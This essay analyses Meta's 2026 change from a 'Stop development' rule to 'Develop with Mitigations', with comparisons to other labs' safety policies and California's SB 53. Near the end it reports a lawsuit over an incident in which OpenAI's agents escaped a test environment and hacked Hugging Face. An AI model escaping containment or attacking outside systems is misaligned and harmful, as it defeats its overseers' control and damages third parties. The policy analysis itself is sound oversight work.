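Meta has not set out a full defence of the change, but one can be drawn from the framework. The argument would be that the strict 2025 rule would have achieved little, because it would seldom have applied once rivals had similar models, and Meta would probably never have stopped development under it. The 2026 rule is milder, but Meta might use it because it can restrict training even when a model is only a material factor.

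Meta's case also rests partly on benefits. A model that finds software flaws can help people fix them as well as exploit them. For a model with strong dual-use cyber skills, Meta says it will study how much attackers and defenders would each gain, and will consider giving access to defenders such as major software providers and widely used open-source projects. It also sees value in letting trusted scientists use chemical and biological capabilities with fewer safeguards, under controlled access. These benefits are a good argument against a ban on release, but a weaker one against the old rule for critical-risk models, which Meta could already have avoided by planning a deployment to a few vetted defenders.

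Meta admits that measuring benefits is partly subjective, and it gives no formula for weighing them against risks. It says only that it wants to mitigate significant risks adequately without eliminating the benefits. Someone who distrusts Meta could read this as permission to accept more risk when the expected benefits are large. For deployment, at least, the requirement to reduce risk to moderate or lower limits how much more Meta could accept.

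The new reports also make it easier to check Meta's work. In each one, Meta has to justify its rating of the residual risk, explain how it decided that its mitigations were adequate, and disclose known problems with its tests. But Meta publishes these reports when it releases a model. "Develop with Mitigations" governs the decision to keep developing a critical-risk model, and the framework would not require a public report on that decision if Meta did not release the model. Meta would assess the risk from internal use and give "relevant authorities" a summary "as appropriate".

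### Few critics have addressed the change

Little criticism of this change has been published, probably partly because Meta left it out of its announcement. METR's comparison of company policies dates from December 2025, so it covers only Meta's first version. Zhu's count of the changes is the closest thing to an outside review, but Zhu did not aim to judge whether the new rule is safe enough.

Anthropic's similar decision in February 2026 drew more attention. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* concluded that no major lab still had a binding public commitment to halt development if safety measures fell behind. That seems to overlook Meta, whose 2025 promise that "we will stop development" was still in force when Anthropic revised its policy. The conclusion is more plausible if "binding" means enforceable by someone outside the company.

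Some complaints about the 2025 framework still help in judging the new one. In February 2025, an early reader of that framework found its commitments very general, its threshold for cyberattacks very high and its list of mitigations unpromising.

Meta has largely answered the complaint about cyberattacks. The first cyber outcome it listed in 2025 was a fully automated break-in at a corporate-scale network with best-practice security, such as full patching and multi-factor login. The 2026 scenario requires only security that is typical for that kind of target, and the AI system has to contribute substantially to the attack rather than carry out all of it. Meta's 2025 examples of mitigations were fine-tuning, filters against misuse, geographic and sanctions blocking, and staged release. It now adds example pass marks for safeguards and describes the attackers it will assume. For loss of control,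 though, most of its near-term "mitigation strategies" are plans to research or develop something. The critical tier is still much less specific than the tests for the high tier.

The same reader thought Meta could easily avoid triggering "Stop development" by planning a narrower deployment, or by pointing out that very heavy restrictions would make the model safe even if they also made it much less useful. If so, Meta lost little by deleting the rule. The 2026 deployment route has the same weakness, but the development route mostly avoids it, because a narrower release does not protect a model from theft before release.

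Another objection was that Meta could use a rival's dangerous model to excuse its own. Meta mostly addressed this by changing its baseline to a world without such AI. However, the 2026 glossary still allows the control group in an uplift study, which tests how much a model helps people with a task, to use existing AI models. Such a study could find little uplift simply because the control group already had a good model.

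### Objections to the 2026 text

The obvious objection to "Develop with Mitigations" is that it doesn't automatically halt development. Meta could reply that a model without validated safeguards would have to wait. Before the revision, METR defined a halting commitment as one to stop development if dangerous capabilities emerge before appropriate mitigations are in place. The text below Meta's table would probably still meet that definition, even without the automatic pause.

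The reply is weaker if Meta follows the table, which refers to "acceptable levels" of risk without defining them. In its report on Muse Spark, Meta called the remaining risk "acceptable" for a product that it had rated moderate or lower after mitigation, which suggests that the two standards are the same. But the framework also refers to acceptable levels "commensurate for its deployment mechanism", which suggests that the standard varies with how people will use the model. Meta could clarify this with one sentence in the glossary.

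Meta judges for itself whether it has met the standard. One passage lets either of the two executives who assign the tier approve deployment, while another requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Director of Alignment and Risk works under the Chief AI Officer, Wang, who has the final say on safety and controls the money, staff and computing power for risk work. Wang also runs Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division through which Meta competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) noted.

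Naming the two executives is still an improvement, because outsiders now know whom to hold responsible. Meta also has an internal governance team that reviews risk management, and its board oversees product and regulatory compliance. But the framework does not require the board or anyone outside Meta to approve work on a critical model. Employees' reports of breaches go to the governance team and the same two executives, which might discourage complaints about either executive.

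Meta points out that outsiders can inspect a model when the company publishes its weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that Meta has promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and outside inspection will matter more if it does. Outsiders can then check Meta's claims about finished models, but only after a release that Meta cannot undo, and they cannot check a model still in development this way.

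### How other companies treat the same problem

OpenAI has a rule much like Meta's new one. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which METR quoted in December 2025, requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk when a model reaches the Critical level during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. "Sufficiently" is about as vague as "acceptable", but the trigger is clearer because it depends on what the model can do, not on whether OpenAI thinks it can mitigate the risk. OpenAI also narrowed its policy in April 2025, when it stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*).

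In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the time. This supports the view that flexible rules can lead to real restraint even without a rule headed "Stop", although OpenAI was free to choose when to pause and for how long.

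Anthropic made its rule depend partly on its competitors. Under the February 2026 revision, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it would consider a delay if it had a "significant lead", or if there were strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models were using robust safety measures. If rivals were moving ahead with weaker protections, it would "not necessarily delay", according to Tech Newsday. Meta's rule has no such exception, so it is firmer as written. But Anthropic at least gives a reason for not stopping, which is that a pause by one careful company may achieve little if less careful ones continue. Meta might well agree, but it has not given this as a reason for its own change.

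**Google DeepMind** uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. METR counted version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Meta's 2025 framework among eight policies with a condition for halting development.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a stricter alternative. According to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*, developers would agree on common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text, and would commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a set milestone. A single company could not loosen such a limit by revising its own policy. Wang warned within hours that people could hardly control "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that keeps improving itself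 without limits, but Expansión noted that he proposed no specific changes.

### What the law requires

The commitments Meta made in Seoul in 2024 are voluntary. The main legal constraint on its framework is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and comply with it. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they deploy a new frontier model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

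SB 53 applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Meta easily meets the revenue test. The computing test is less certain, because Meta does not seem to have published a total for Muse Spark. Fortune (2026) reported Meta's claim that its new methods match its older Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power, but that is little help in estimating the total. Since Meta planned to train larger models after Muse Spark, the law probably covers it by now.

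Meta seems to have written version 2 with SB 53 in mind, although it does not name the law. Like the law, the framework has a 10^26 threshold, a yearly review, justifications for changes and summaries of internal risks for the authorities. Its wording on employee reports, "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", also matches the law. This somewhat weakens the case for the revision, because a company covered by the law would have to do several of these things anyway.

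If SB 53 covered Meta in April, the justification for the new critical rule was due by 7 May. Meta would presumably point to the change log and the post of 8 April. Neither explains why Meta dropped "Stop development", but California might accept them because SB 53 does not specify how detailed a justification must be. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Meta's phrase "more rigorous" probably does not break this ban, given how many duties Meta added.

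SB 53 does not require any company to have a stop rule. A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency. This creates an awkward incentive to loosen promises, because a company can break the law by failing to keep a strict promise but not by replacing it with a looser one. If Meta was covered from January, "Stop development" was legally enforceable for about three months before Meta removed it. There is no evidence that Meta removed it for this reason, and a company worried only about legal exposure would hardly have added so many other promises.

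The penalties are small for a company of Meta's size. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and a California Legislature bill analysis lists a company's failure to follow its own framework as a violation. By comparison, Meta invested about $14.3 billion in Scale AI in June 2025. The rule for critical-risk models could also be hard to enforce. California could check whether Meta had completed its assessments and validated its safeguards, but it would struggle to show that a risk exceeded an undefined "acceptable" level.

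Older laws may matter more. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit is relevant to Meta because it concerns what a company does with a model before release.

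The claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explained. The state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation. It also wants court orders and the surrender of profits, which could cost far more. OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims yet, but if the state wins, prosecutors could try the same approach against any developer whose conduct falls short of its published safety policy.
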